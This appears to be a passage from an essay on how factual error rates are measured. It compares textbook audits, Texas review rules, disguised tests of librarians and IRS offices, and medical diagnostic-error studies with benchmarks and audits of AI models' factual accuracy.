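This is one parent's account of one book, and Lyon was not neutral. But it means that someone has to audit the new text to count its errors, because subtracting the publisher's count of corrections from the old error count won't give an accurate total.

In *Middle-School Texts Don't Make the Grade*, an article for physicists, Hubisz (2003) repeated that none of the 12 most popular middle-school texts was acceptable, but he did not report a new audit. He blamed the way publishers made the books. In-house staff wrote sections to fit the topics that states required, often from dictionaries and encyclopedias, and with so many contributors they easily missed contradictions. He also blamed the state committees that chose the books, because their members typically knew little physical science and liked attractive pictures. With a second grant, he had set up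 a website where teachers could find reviews and discuss problems. It had about 50,000 visits in its first year, but it gave him no power to make publishers change anything.

### Official approval in Texas

Texas law requires publishers to guarantee that their teaching materials are "free from factual error", and the State Board of Education must reach the same conclusion before it approves them. The formal target is therefore zero errors.

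The Texas Education Agency's *Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* defines a factual error as a verified error of fact or any other error that would interfere with learning, including significant mistakes in grammar or punctuation. A count of "factual errors" in Texas can therefore include faults that are not false claims.

The Texas Education Agency, the state's education department, recruits panels of paid reviewers. For 2026 it offered at least $5,000 to those who judge quality and $3,500 to those who judge whether material is suitable for schools, according to its *English Language Arts Newsletter, December 2025* (2025). All reviewers had to live in Texas, and the quality reviewers needed three years of teaching or similar experience. Any Texas resident could also report errors through the agency's *IMRA 2026 Public Feedback Form* until July 31, 2026, before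 the board held hearings. The agency sends the comments to the publisher and the board, which posts them online.

Approval can come with a list of required corrections. Over the following year, the Texas Education Agency checks whether the publisher has made them and tells the State Board of Education about any that remain, along with any new errors. The board's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026) dealt with publishers that had missed required changes or introduced errors while making them. The proposed motion would have given them until July 31, or until the materials reached students and teachers if that was sooner. Publishers that missed the deadline could face fines or removal from the approved list.

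The law allows "reasonable" penalties, and the board has set the details in rules. One version, in the Texas State Board of Education's *Text of Proposed Amendment to 19 TAC*, would fine publishers $5,000 for each required correction they failed to make on time. A publisher could avoid a penalty for errors discovered after a sale by correcting them within 60 days of learning about them. It would have to revise the online version, send corrections to schools that already had the material, and stop distributing uncorrected copies. The board could also reduce or waive a fine depending on how serious the violation was.

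An older approach based penalties on the severity of the error. Rule text in the Texas Register (1994) covered errors found after the publisher had submitted its own corrections but before the board adopted the book, and set penalties of $300 for a "substantial" error and $100 for a "technical" one.

The proposed $5,000 rule would mostly fine publishers for failing to fix errors rather than for making them. The law requires textbooks to be free of errors, but in practice the state tolerates errors for a limited time, rather than up to a set percentage. A publisher that promptly corrected 50 errors in a book could avoid a fine, even though another could be fined for ignoring a single error.

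### The Bluebonnet corrections

The system came under strain when the state began publishing its own lessons. The Texas Education Agency developed Bluebonnet Learning, a set of reading and mathematics lessons, and the board approved it in November 2024. In 2025 teachers and administrators complained about problems such as a missing story and pages falling out. In January 2026 the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 changes (The Texas Tribune, 2026), whereas four other publishers had asked for a total of 16.

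The 4,200 figure is not a count of factual errors, so it does not show that Bluebonnet is hundreds of times worse, as that comparison suggests. It included 547 requests to replace images because of licensing issues, as well as fixes to formatting and page numbers. An agency spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that some changes were simply improvements that teachers had suggested. WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026) reports that another official called the factual errors "minimal" but did not say how many there were. The agency had good reason to play down the errors, so this description is much less reliable than a count would be.

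The counting method also inflated the total. The agency had to submit every change separately, and some minor errors appeared in several units. The proposed penalty rule would count an identical error in several components only once. Bluebonnet was also much bigger than the other publishers' products, with changes to more than 2,100 components. Even so, board members called the total highly unusual, and neither size nor double counting seems likely to explain the whole gap between 4,200 and 16.

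The board put off its decision in January because members wanted more time to read the list, so the uncorrected lessons stayed in use. About a quarter of the state's school districts, with some 400,000 students, had said they were using at least part of the reading course. On February 25 the board approved the changes by 9 votes to 6. The Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes State Board of Education February 2026* (2026) record a deadline of 30 days for correcting the digital versions and of the next press run for the printed ones, so a student with a paper copy could be reading a known error long after the online version was corrected.

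Replacing the printed materials will cost taxpayers up to $8.4 million, The Texas Tribune reported in June, or about $2,000 for each change. The agency said it had fired the vendor responsible and changed its contracts so that vendors would pay for such errors in future. But an agency official had told the board in February that its rules did not specify how to hold anyone accountable for errors in the state's own materials. Pam Little, the board's vice chair, worried about what would happen if a private publisher now submitted materials with 3,000 errors. She told FOX 26 Houston that the board had "set a precedent for sloppy publishing" (*Texas education board approves more than 4,000 corrections to Bible-infused Bluebonnet curriculum*, 2026).

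### Who has to fix an error

For all its faults, the Texas system provides two things that Hubisz could not. The first is someone who is required to correct errors. Hubisz's reviewers struggled to find anyone with the authority to correct a book. None of the listed authors they contacted claimed to have written one, and some editors told them "Our experts disagree with you". In Texas the publisher has a duty to the state to correct its materials, whether or not a misled reader could sue it. Even with Bluebonnet, where the penalties were unclear, everyone knew which agency had to make the changes.

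The second is a public record of what changed. In the Texas Education Agency's *IMRA 2024 Required Corrections*, a reviewer reported that a kindergarten worksheet from the publisher Savvas Learning was titled "Narrative Writing" instead of "Informational Writing". The entry lists the product, the page (322) and the publisher's reply that it had fixed the title, with a link to the new version. The error is trivial, but a teacher can open the link and check the correction, whereas Lyon had to search each new printing of his daughter's textbook to find out what the publisher had fixed.

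## Expert advice: test questions from disguised callers

Spoken advice leaves no text to review. When a tax official gives a wrong answer, the taxpayer usually doesn't realize it, and nobody else hears it. Auditors therefore pose as members of the public and ask questions whose answers they already know. Librarians call this unobtrusive testing. Childers (1991), in *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference*, drew on more than sixty library studies from the previous twenty years.

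The disguise matters because people may take more care when they know someone is grading them. *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries* (Weech and Goldhor, 1982) found a statistically significant difference between the results of open and disguised tests.

### The 55 percent rule

In 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published the best-known disguised test of libraries. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes how it worked. Hernon and McClure wrote 15 questions with definite answers, each asking for a fact or the details of a publication. US government documents contained all the answers, and the researchers tested only libraries in a federal program that supplied those documents, so no library should have failed for lack of the right source. They chose 26 of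 the program's 1,400 libraries, one public and one academic in each city.

Next they trained graduate students to pose as library users. At each library the students put seven questions to the general reference librarians and eight to the specialists in government documents, for a total of 390 questions. Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* reports that the students neither suggested where to look nor encouraged the librarian to refer them elsewhere. If a librarian only pointed to a source, the student briefly pretended to examine it and then came back for more help.

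The researchers then compared the replies with the correct answers. The librarians had got 241 of the 390 right, or 62%.

Of the 149 failures, 96 were wrong answers, 30 were "don't know" without a referral, and 23 were mistaken claims that the library had no source for the answer. So the students got a wrong answer to about 25% of their questions (96 ÷ 390), not 38%. The 23 mistaken claims are hard to classify because they left the student without an answer, as an abstention does, but were also false. Counting them as errors raises the rate to 31%.

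Hernon and McClure combined their result with earlier ones, for a range of 50% to 62%, and proposed that librarians answer about 55% of such questions correctly. This became known as the 55 percent rule. They also asked whether libraries should keep spending so much on reference desks if trained staff did no better. Librarians reacted "first with shock, then with denial", according to a later overview that Tewell quotes.

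### Hard questions and everyday questions

Andrew Hubbertz raised the most damaging objection in 2005, summarized in *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton librarian's blog. People who design these tests tend to drop questions that nearly every librarian gets right or nearly every librarian gets wrong, because those questions don't separate good libraries from bad ones. The remaining questions will produce middling scores almost regardless of how good the service is.

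Suppose a library receives 1,000 questions. Its staff get 95% of the 700 easy ones right, 55% of the 200 medium ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. They answer 785 correctly, or 79%. A test that used only the medium questions would put their accuracy at 55%.

Results from other libraries support Hubbertz. For *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (2007), Agosto and Anderton called the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada. They asked five easy questions, such as the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana, and got 117 correct answers out of 125 (93.6%). They also cite a test of rural libraries that found 81% accuracy on questions such as "What is a nautical mile?" A Canadian test on current news, which included a question about whether Canada allowed the sale of a particular gasoline additive, found only 34.2%. The libraries also differed,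 but a range from 34% to 94% is hard to explain without differences in the questions.

Using real users' questions would avoid the problem. *Alternatives to Deception*, a blog post, describes a 2005 study by Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske of 419 questions in chat transcripts from the University of Maryland, where librarians answered 91.72% correctly. About 41% of the questions concerned policies and procedures, which staff should know well, so this figure doesn't show how they would do on obscure facts. The post favors such studies for a different reason, arguing that lying to librarians is wrong and wastes their time. But transcripts make more work for the auditor, because someone has to establish the right answer to every question afterward.

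Other critics pointed out that the test questions covered little of a librarian's work. In 1987 M. Schumacher argued that adding routine questions would raise the score dramatically. Whitlatch surveyed users and librarians at five academic libraries in California and found that only 11.3% of questions were requests for a specific fact and 18% were about locating a particular publication. Most users wanted material on a subject or help using the library's sources.

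Hernon and McClure replied that factual and bibliographic questions obviously did not represent everything that users ask, and that studies using other methods had reached similar results. In one such study, which Whitlatch also discusses, about 56% of users surveyed at 31 libraries said they had found just what they wanted and were completely satisfied. This result is weaker support than it seems, because a user can be satisfied with a false answer or dissatisfied with a correct one.

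Hernon and McClure also regarded their questions as easier than average. Whitlatch found limited evidence against this. The librarians she surveyed said that factual questions were less like the others they answered and required sources they used less often, but her sample contained only 29 factual questions.

The results also depend on how the replies are scored. In 1983 testers asked 40 questions at each of 60 library outlets in Maryland, 2,400 in all. The researchers counted only complete, correct answers, which made up 55%. Dudak, in *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, raised the share to 80.7% by including replies that named a source with the answer, gave directions that led to it, or referred the user to another organization. This is too generous, since the published table doesn't show whether the 175 outside referrals led to an answer. But Dudak is right that most of the failures were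 not incorrect answers. Only 136 replies, or 5.7%, were incorrect, a much lower share than Hernon and McClure's 25%, even though the two tests had similar overall scores.

The 55 percent rule is a poor baseline for what a librarian usually gets right. Disguised tests are better suited to comparing libraries, provided that every library gets the same questions. In Hernon and McClure's study, documents specialists scored 65% and general librarians 59%, but the two groups answered different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

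### Three accuracy rates for the same tax advice

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs walk-in offices where people can ask about tax law. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, has repeatedly sent staff disguised as taxpayers to these offices. TIGTA's *Customer Accuracy at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Little Improvement* (2005) calculates accuracy in three ways from one set of visits.

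The auditors wrote 46 scenarios about 27 tax topics, each requiring employees to ask for more information before answering. For example, to tell whether a parent can claim a 19-year-old as a dependent, an employee must know the child's citizenship, marital status and income, and how much support the parent provides. The IRS manual for employees lists 37 questions on dependents. Between January and April 2005, the auditors made 104 visits to 50 offices and asked 196 questions, usually two per visit.

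Employees answered 129 questions correctly and 42 incorrectly. They responded to another 21 with a referral to a telephone line or publication, and declined to help with the last four. In TIGTA's *Customer Service at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Improvement* (2006), the inspectors repeated the exercise with 200 questions and the same three calculations:

| Calculation | 2005 | 2006 | Who used it |
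|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers ÷ all questions | 129 ÷ 196 = 66% | 145 ÷ 200 = 73% | TIGTA |
| Correct answers ÷ questions answered | 129 ÷ 171 = 75% | 145 ÷ 174 = 83% | The IRS, when reporting its accuracy |
| Correct answers that followed the required procedure ÷ questions answered | 67 ÷ 171 = 39% | 86 ÷ 174 = 49% | The IRS's new internal quality system |
| Official goal | 81% | 80% | The IRS |

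TIGTA divided the number of correct answers by all the questions because it wanted to know whether taxpayers got the answers they came for. The IRS left out questions that ended in a referral or a refusal, arguing that these are not wrong answers. The 66% is more useful to a taxpayer deciding whether to visit an office, and the 75% to one deciding whether to believe an answer already received. Wrong answers were given to 21% of all the questions (42 ÷ 196), which neither figure shows directly. AI testers also have to choose whether to count abstentions in the total.

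The 66% also depends on smaller scoring decisions. Five referrals that the auditors judged correct still lowered the score. But the 129 correct answers included 10 that the auditors classed as correct but incomplete. If those had not counted as correct, the rate would have been 61%.

The IRS's quality system was much stricter than the calculation the agency used in public. The system accepted an answer only if the employee had also consulted the manual or the right publication and asked all the appropriate questions. In 2005, 62 of the 129 correct answers did not meet this requirement.

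There is a good reason to count some correct answers as failures. An employee who doesn't ask about a child's income may be right about this child and wrong about the next one. The 39% therefore helps show how employees work, and a manager might reasonably care about it more than the other two figures. It is not a factual error rate, because it includes cases where the taxpayer received the right answer and so was not misled.

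The IRS planned to measure this by having managers watch a statistical sample of employees' conversations with taxpayers. Such a sample can cover the questions people really ask, which TIGTA's scenarios could not. But employees may be more careful while a manager is watching, and the managers would be grading their own offices.

In 2006, the IRS met its goal of 80% by its own count (83%) but missed it by TIGTA's (73%). In 2005, it had missed the goal by every count.

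The gap can be larger when employees are reluctant to answer. In 2006 the auditors also asked 80 questions about tax relief for hurricane victims at 20 other offices. TIGTA counted 60 correct answers, or 75%. Employees left 14 questions unanswered, so the IRS method gave 91% (60 ÷ 66).

The manual contained errors on two topics, so when the auditors followed it in 2005, they reached the correct answer for only 43 of their 46 scenarios. An employee who followed the manual as the IRS required could still have answered the other three incorrectly.

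### From 2002 to 2026

TIGTA published comparable results for five years. The last column below applies the IRS method to them, using rounded percentages for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Incorrect | Referred or not helped | Correct, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 51% | 29% | 21% | 64% |
| 2003 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 73% |
| 2004 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| 2005 | 66% | 21% | 13% | 75% |
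| 2006 | 73% | 15% | 13% | 83% |

The share of correct answers rose from 51% to 70% in 2003 mainly because employees stopped sending so many people away to read a publication. They had done this for 20% of the questions in 2002, but did it for only 3% a year later. Incorrect answers fell by only three percentage points, so employees' knowledge of tax law may not have improved much.

The improvement in 2006 is also uncertain. TIGTA excluded the offices it had visited in 2005 and chose ones that handled many tax law questions, whose employees may have had more practice. It also used a different set of scenarios. With about 200 questions a year, a rise of seven points could be due to chance.

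In 2006, employees who used the manual got 85% of the questions right, compared with 45% for those who didn't. TIGTA blamed many of the errors on employees' failure to use it. This is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the manual's effect, because some of the employees who didn't use it had been unable to find the topic in it.

TIGTA (2007) reported that its disguised auditors generally had positive experiences when they asked about tax law. Its recent tests have been much narrower. For TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve Services* (2025), auditors made 28 visits in 2024 and received help on 19 of them, each time asking one of three questions. They got four inaccurate answers and four incomplete ones. In all four incomplete cases, the employee told the auditor to use the IRS website, which in 2005 would probably have counted as a referral. Excluding those, 4 of 15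 answers (27%) were wrong, which is close to the 25% in 2005. But 15 answers are far too few to establish that the error rate had not changed.

The latest results, in TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), look much worse. TIGTA staff made 91 visits to 82 offices in 2025. They received full assistance on 61 visits, and got wrong guidance on 28 of those 61 (46%).

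Twenty of the 28 errors came from one question. The auditors asked whether someone could reclaim their share of a joint tax refund that the IRS had taken to pay their spouse's unpaid debt. They can, through what the IRS calls injured spouse relief. Employees may have confused this with innocent spouse relief, which covers tax that a couple owes because of one partner's errors on a joint return. Employees had mixed up the two in 2024, when two auditors asked about innocent spouse relief and were told about injured spouse relief.

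Employees made four errors on each of the other two questions, which were about selling a home and a tax credit for college costs. TIGTA did not publish how many times its staff asked each question. If they asked all three about equally often, employees got the injured spouse question wrong nearly every time and the other two only about a fifth of the time. Replacing that one question could have more than halved the error rate.

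The 46% leaves out some other bad answers too. On 19 of the 30 visits without full assistance, employees, often greeters at the entrance, gave inaccurate or incomplete replies in brief conversations. Of the other visits, guards refused entry on nine and the office was unexpectedly closed on two. Including the 19 brief conversations raises the share of wrong or incomplete replies to 59% (47 ÷ 80). In 2005 TIGTA had insisted on counting questions that employees did not properly answer, so the 59% is closer to its earlier method than the 46%.

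These results are good evidence that employees were getting a particular question wrong, and the IRS agreed to more training. They don't show that tax advice in general had become worse since 2006. TIGTA used only three questions and picked the offices by hand, mainly according to where its staff were available. In 2005 it had also chosen offices partly for proximity, to save travel, and warned that the results could not be projected to all offices. About 679,000 people visited with tax law questions in that filing season. The sample doesn't justify multiplying this number by 21% to conclude that the IRS misled more than 140,000 of them.

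### Medicare's helpline and paid tax preparers

In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested the telephone helpline of Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older people. It made 420 calls, asking each of six questions 70 times. The GAO judged 61% of the responses accurate and 29% inaccurate, and its callers got no answer on the other 10% of calls. Leaving out the calls that got no answer, as the IRS preferred, would make the accuracy rate about 68% (61 ÷ 90).

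Asking the same question 70 times gives a fairly good estimate of how often the helpline answers it wrong. But six questions are a very small sample of what people want to know about Medicare, and making thousands more calls with the same six would not show how well the helpline answers other questions. TIGTA's 2005 test covered much more of its subject with 46 scenarios, but auditors used each one only about four times, too few for more than a very rough estimate of the error rate on any single question.

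For a 2014 report, GAO investigators took made-up tax cases to 19 paid tax preparers. Only two calculated the correct refund. The mistakes ranged from a refund $52 too small to one $3,718 too large. The GAO acknowledged that 19 visits can't represent the whole industry. Volunteers who prepare returns for free have also done badly in tests. *Oversight and Accuracy of Tax Returns Continue to Be Problems* gives their accuracy rates as 0% for 2004 and 39% for 2006.

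The GAO scored whole tax returns, so one mistake anywhere counted against a return, as it would against a long encyclopedia article. A preparer who gets each of ten independent decisions right 90% of the time will get only 35% of returns entirely correct. The figures above therefore don't show that paid preparers know much less than the employees in IRS offices.

Auditors can roughly measure the severity of a mistake on a tax return by its size in dollars, but the IRS office tests had no similar measure.

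### Diagnostic errors in patient records

Researchers sometimes send actors posing as patients to doctors. Actors can describe symptoms but can't fake a tumour on a scan, so estimates of how often doctors make diagnostic errors come mainly from the records of real patients.

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three earlier studies of American clinics. In two of them, software searched patient records for signs of possible errors, such as an unexpected return soon after a first visit, or an abnormal finding related to bowel cancer that nobody had followed up. The third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer. In all three, reviewers read the records and counted an error only if a doctor had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis with the evidence available.

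The combined estimate was that errors affected 5.08% of American adults each year, or about 12 million people, and the researchers thought about half of these errors could be harmful. Many people see a doctor several times a year, so the error rate per visit is probably lower.

Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, started instead from 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, and multiplied the number of new cases by error rates from earlier research. On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of cases ended in death or permanent disability as a result. Extending the calculation to all diseases gave about 795,000 serious harms a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million.

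The 11.1% and 5.08% figures don't conflict, because they have different denominators. Newman-Toker and colleagues divided by cases of dangerous disease, while Singh and colleagues divided by adults, most of whom have no such disease in a given year. Starting with people who have a disease also leaves out healthy people who were told they had it. Neither figure is the share of a doctor's statements that are false, so neither can be compared directly with an assistant's error rate per claim.

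Reviewers can use patient records to find what a disguised test misses, including rare diseases and the harm errors cause. But they can find an error only if something later in the records points to it. They may miss a wrong diagnosis if the patient recovers anyway or goes to another clinic. Reviewers who know how the illness turned out may also think the correct diagnosis was more obvious than it was at the time. And they can't see what the doctor said but didn't write down.

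A disguised auditor hears exactly what the adviser says and knows the right answer in advance. But the auditor can ask only a few prepared questions and never finds out what would have happened to someone who followed the advice. A real taxpayer given a wrong answer might have noticed the mistake while filling in the form, or might have lost a refund.

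## How the factual errors of AI assistants are measured

Like the disguised auditors who visited tax offices, testers of AI assistants mostly ask questions whose answers they already know and compare the replies. Their samples are far larger than TIGTA's because an assistant can answer thousands of questions in a day. But the score still depends heavily on which questions the testers choose, a weakness Hubbertz also found in the library tests.

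### Short questions with one right answer

The best-known question set is OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. The final set has 4,326 questions.

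The annotators also had to check four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. GPT-4o later answered 38% of the questions correctly. Because the annotators had dropped the questions that similar models answered correctly every time, this score is a very poor guide to how often GPT-4o was wrong in ordinary use.

An AI model compares each reply with the answer key and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the whole answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so a reply that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. A reply that neither gives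 the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

The answer key was less reliable than the grader. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and 28 of the mismatches with the key came from faults in the questions or the key itself. For example, one question asked when an exhibition in Canada had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years. The researchers therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions had such faults.

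The same check gives a small human baseline. The third annotator had an error rate of 1.3%, with 13 mistakes of their own, such as misreading a source or giving only part of a date. But the set probably contains few questions that people find hard to look up, because two people had already agreed on every answer.

Google researchers revised the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They found that 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates like these and balanced the topics. They also changed how numbers are graded. Under the old rules, a model that put the number of UN volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was marked wrong because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

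At one stage, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is four times the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues estimated. One likely reason is that Haas and colleagues had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. When the answer key is faulty, models that know the right answer are marked wrong, so selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with faulty keys.

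These repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. The researchers then dropped 73 questions that every leading model answered correctly, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. The model, which was unchanged throughout, had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA.

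The September 2025 results also show how much abstention matters. GPT-5 got 51% of the questions right and 44% wrong. Claude Opus 4 got 19% right and 16% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. Both were right about 54% of the time when they answered.

All these scores are for models without web search or other tools. With tools, performance on SimpleQA Verified is "near perfect", according to Haas and colleagues, so the set can't be used to rank assistants that look things up. It also covers a narrow part of what people ask. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, politics, science and technology, and art make up half of the questions, and 61% of the answers are a date, a person or a number. The format doesn't suit questions such as whether a parent can claim a 19-year-old as a dependent.

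The newest models mostly appear on other tests. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that it was the model least likely to hallucinate, based on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get fully right. Voss lists Gemini 4 Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it got at most 2.3% of all the questions wrong (4.2% of 55%), compared with about 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is an excellent result, but if its accuracy is close to 45%, it also left about half of the questions without a full answer.

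### Checking every claim in a long answer

SimpleQA's grader checks only the part of a reply that answers the question. To find errors in the rest, testers split the reply into claims and look for evidence that supports or contradicts each one.

How testers count claims that the evidence doesn't settle can affect the error rate more than anything else. Researchers who use FActScore, a method from 2023, break biographies into short facts and calculate the share that Wikipedia supports, so a true fact that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the model. For the GPT-5-mini encyclopedia articles that Saeed and Razniewski checked, the error rate would be 1.2% if testers counted only contradicted claims and almost 32% if they counted every unsupported claim.

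Counting errors per claim also favours short answers, since a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little. The researchers behind SAFE, the automatic checking method from 2024, dealt with this by choosing a number K of supported claims that a reader would want, and combining two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ (supported + unsupported claims)

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

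score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 64. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 8% (5 of 64), and scores 14%. An answer with 60 supported and 10 unsupported claims scores 90%, even though it has ten possible errors and the first answer has none. The score is a reasonable way to grade essays, but readers can't work out an error rate from it.

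Another approach is to score completeness and accuracy separately and require an answer to pass on both. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about images. Annotators listed the essential facts for each image, and an AI judge passed an answer only if it covered those facts and contradicted nothing known about the image. In one example, a model described a mural of the alphabet and got all four essential facts right, but the answer failed because it said the artist's signature was white when its letters are black. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions in 57% of its answers, but only 46% also covered the essential facts and so passed.

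The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem here than with short answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with people who had reviewed answers sentence by sentence. It caught 78% of the contradictions that the people had marked, and 37% of the contradictions it flagged were false alarms. Testers can correct for these mistakes only if they have measured them.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

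Question sets test a model, but the public uses a product that may add web search, hidden instructions and a different model for each kind of question. For the *New York Times*, Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews as a user would see them. A script typed the SimpleQA questions into Google, retrying several times if no Overview appeared, and saved each Overview with the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each Overview with the answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in it against the cited passages.

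After Google upgraded the underlying model in early 2026, 91% of the AI Overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

The 91% covers only the answer to the question, because GPT-5 did not check the rest of the Overview. If the question was when a museum opened, an Overview with the right year and the wrong address would still count as correct. The share of Overviews with at least one false claim may therefore be well above 9%.

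HallOumi++ checked every claim for source support, not for truth. Oumi calls the unsupported third of the claims "hallucinated", which is misleading because some may be common knowledge, and others may come from a part of the cited page that Google did not highlight or from a source that it did not list. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know exactly what text Google's model was given. Poor source support is still a fault, because it keeps the user from checking the answer quickly. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, also describes the opposite failure, in which Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but told the user that there was no record of his induction.

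Google made two objections: SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and it doesn't reflect what people search for.

Faults in the answer key can explain only part of the result. If 3% of the key is faulty and the Overviews answered all of those questions correctly, their real error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's repaired version differ by no more than about three percentage points. But Haas and colleagues made the set harder again after repairing the key, so similar scores don't show that the faults were harmless.

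Google's other objection is stronger, and Oumi did not really answer it. Nobody, except perhaps Google, knows how AI Overviews would do on a fair sample of Google searches. But that doesn't mean SimpleQA was unfairly hard. Its questions were chosen because models got them wrong from memory, and AI Overviews can search the web. Google's own researchers described models with tools as near perfect on the repaired set, so 91% is not obviously a good score.

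The *Times* multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This figure is best ignored because it assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA, neither of which is likely.

Auditing a live product is also difficult in practice. Oumi could assess only the Overviews whose cited passages it found, so its percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,326 Overviews. Its script also repeated questions when Google at first showed no Overview, and those may be the questions for which Google's system had the lowest confidence. The product can also change during a study. On about February 2, 2026, during the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of answers to voters, Google began to replace written summaries with lists of links for some topics.

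Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building AI models, including checkers like HallOumi, and its post about the audit offers readers free credits. Google has an equally obvious interest in the opposite conclusion. An outsider could settle part of the dispute by rechecking a sample by hand. Oumi did some of this itself, but the sample it describes consisted of only 25 accurate Overviews. On that sample, the checker raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of the problems. The post uses the names of both HallOumi++ and its predecessor, so it is unclear which one was tested.

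### Reviews by journalists and fact-checkers

Human reviewers can judge things that can't be checked against a short answer key, such as whether a reply misrepresents a news story. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy.

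Newspapers tended to report the 45%, but the 20% is closer to a factual error rate. The gap was larger in a study by Forum AI, a company run by Campbell Brown, Meta's former head of news partnerships. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

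Some reviewers test assistants with prompts based on false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of such prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, as reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). This method tests how assistants handle prompts designed to draw out errors, which most users' questions are not.

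A test that uses trap questions is more useful when it also puts them to an alternative to AI assistants. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. A chatbot failed if, for instance, it repeated a false narrative as true or didn't challenge a false premise. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though the search engines had a much easier test to pass. The Decoder had complained that Oumi's audit lacked this kind of comparison.

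The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried to capture something that single tests miss. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. (In August, when Full Fact (2026) had asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, several models did give misinformation.)

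Chatbots mostly erred by giving old figures or policies as current, or by giving rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Neither kind of mistake would show up much in SimpleQA, which was designed to avoid questions whose answers change over time.

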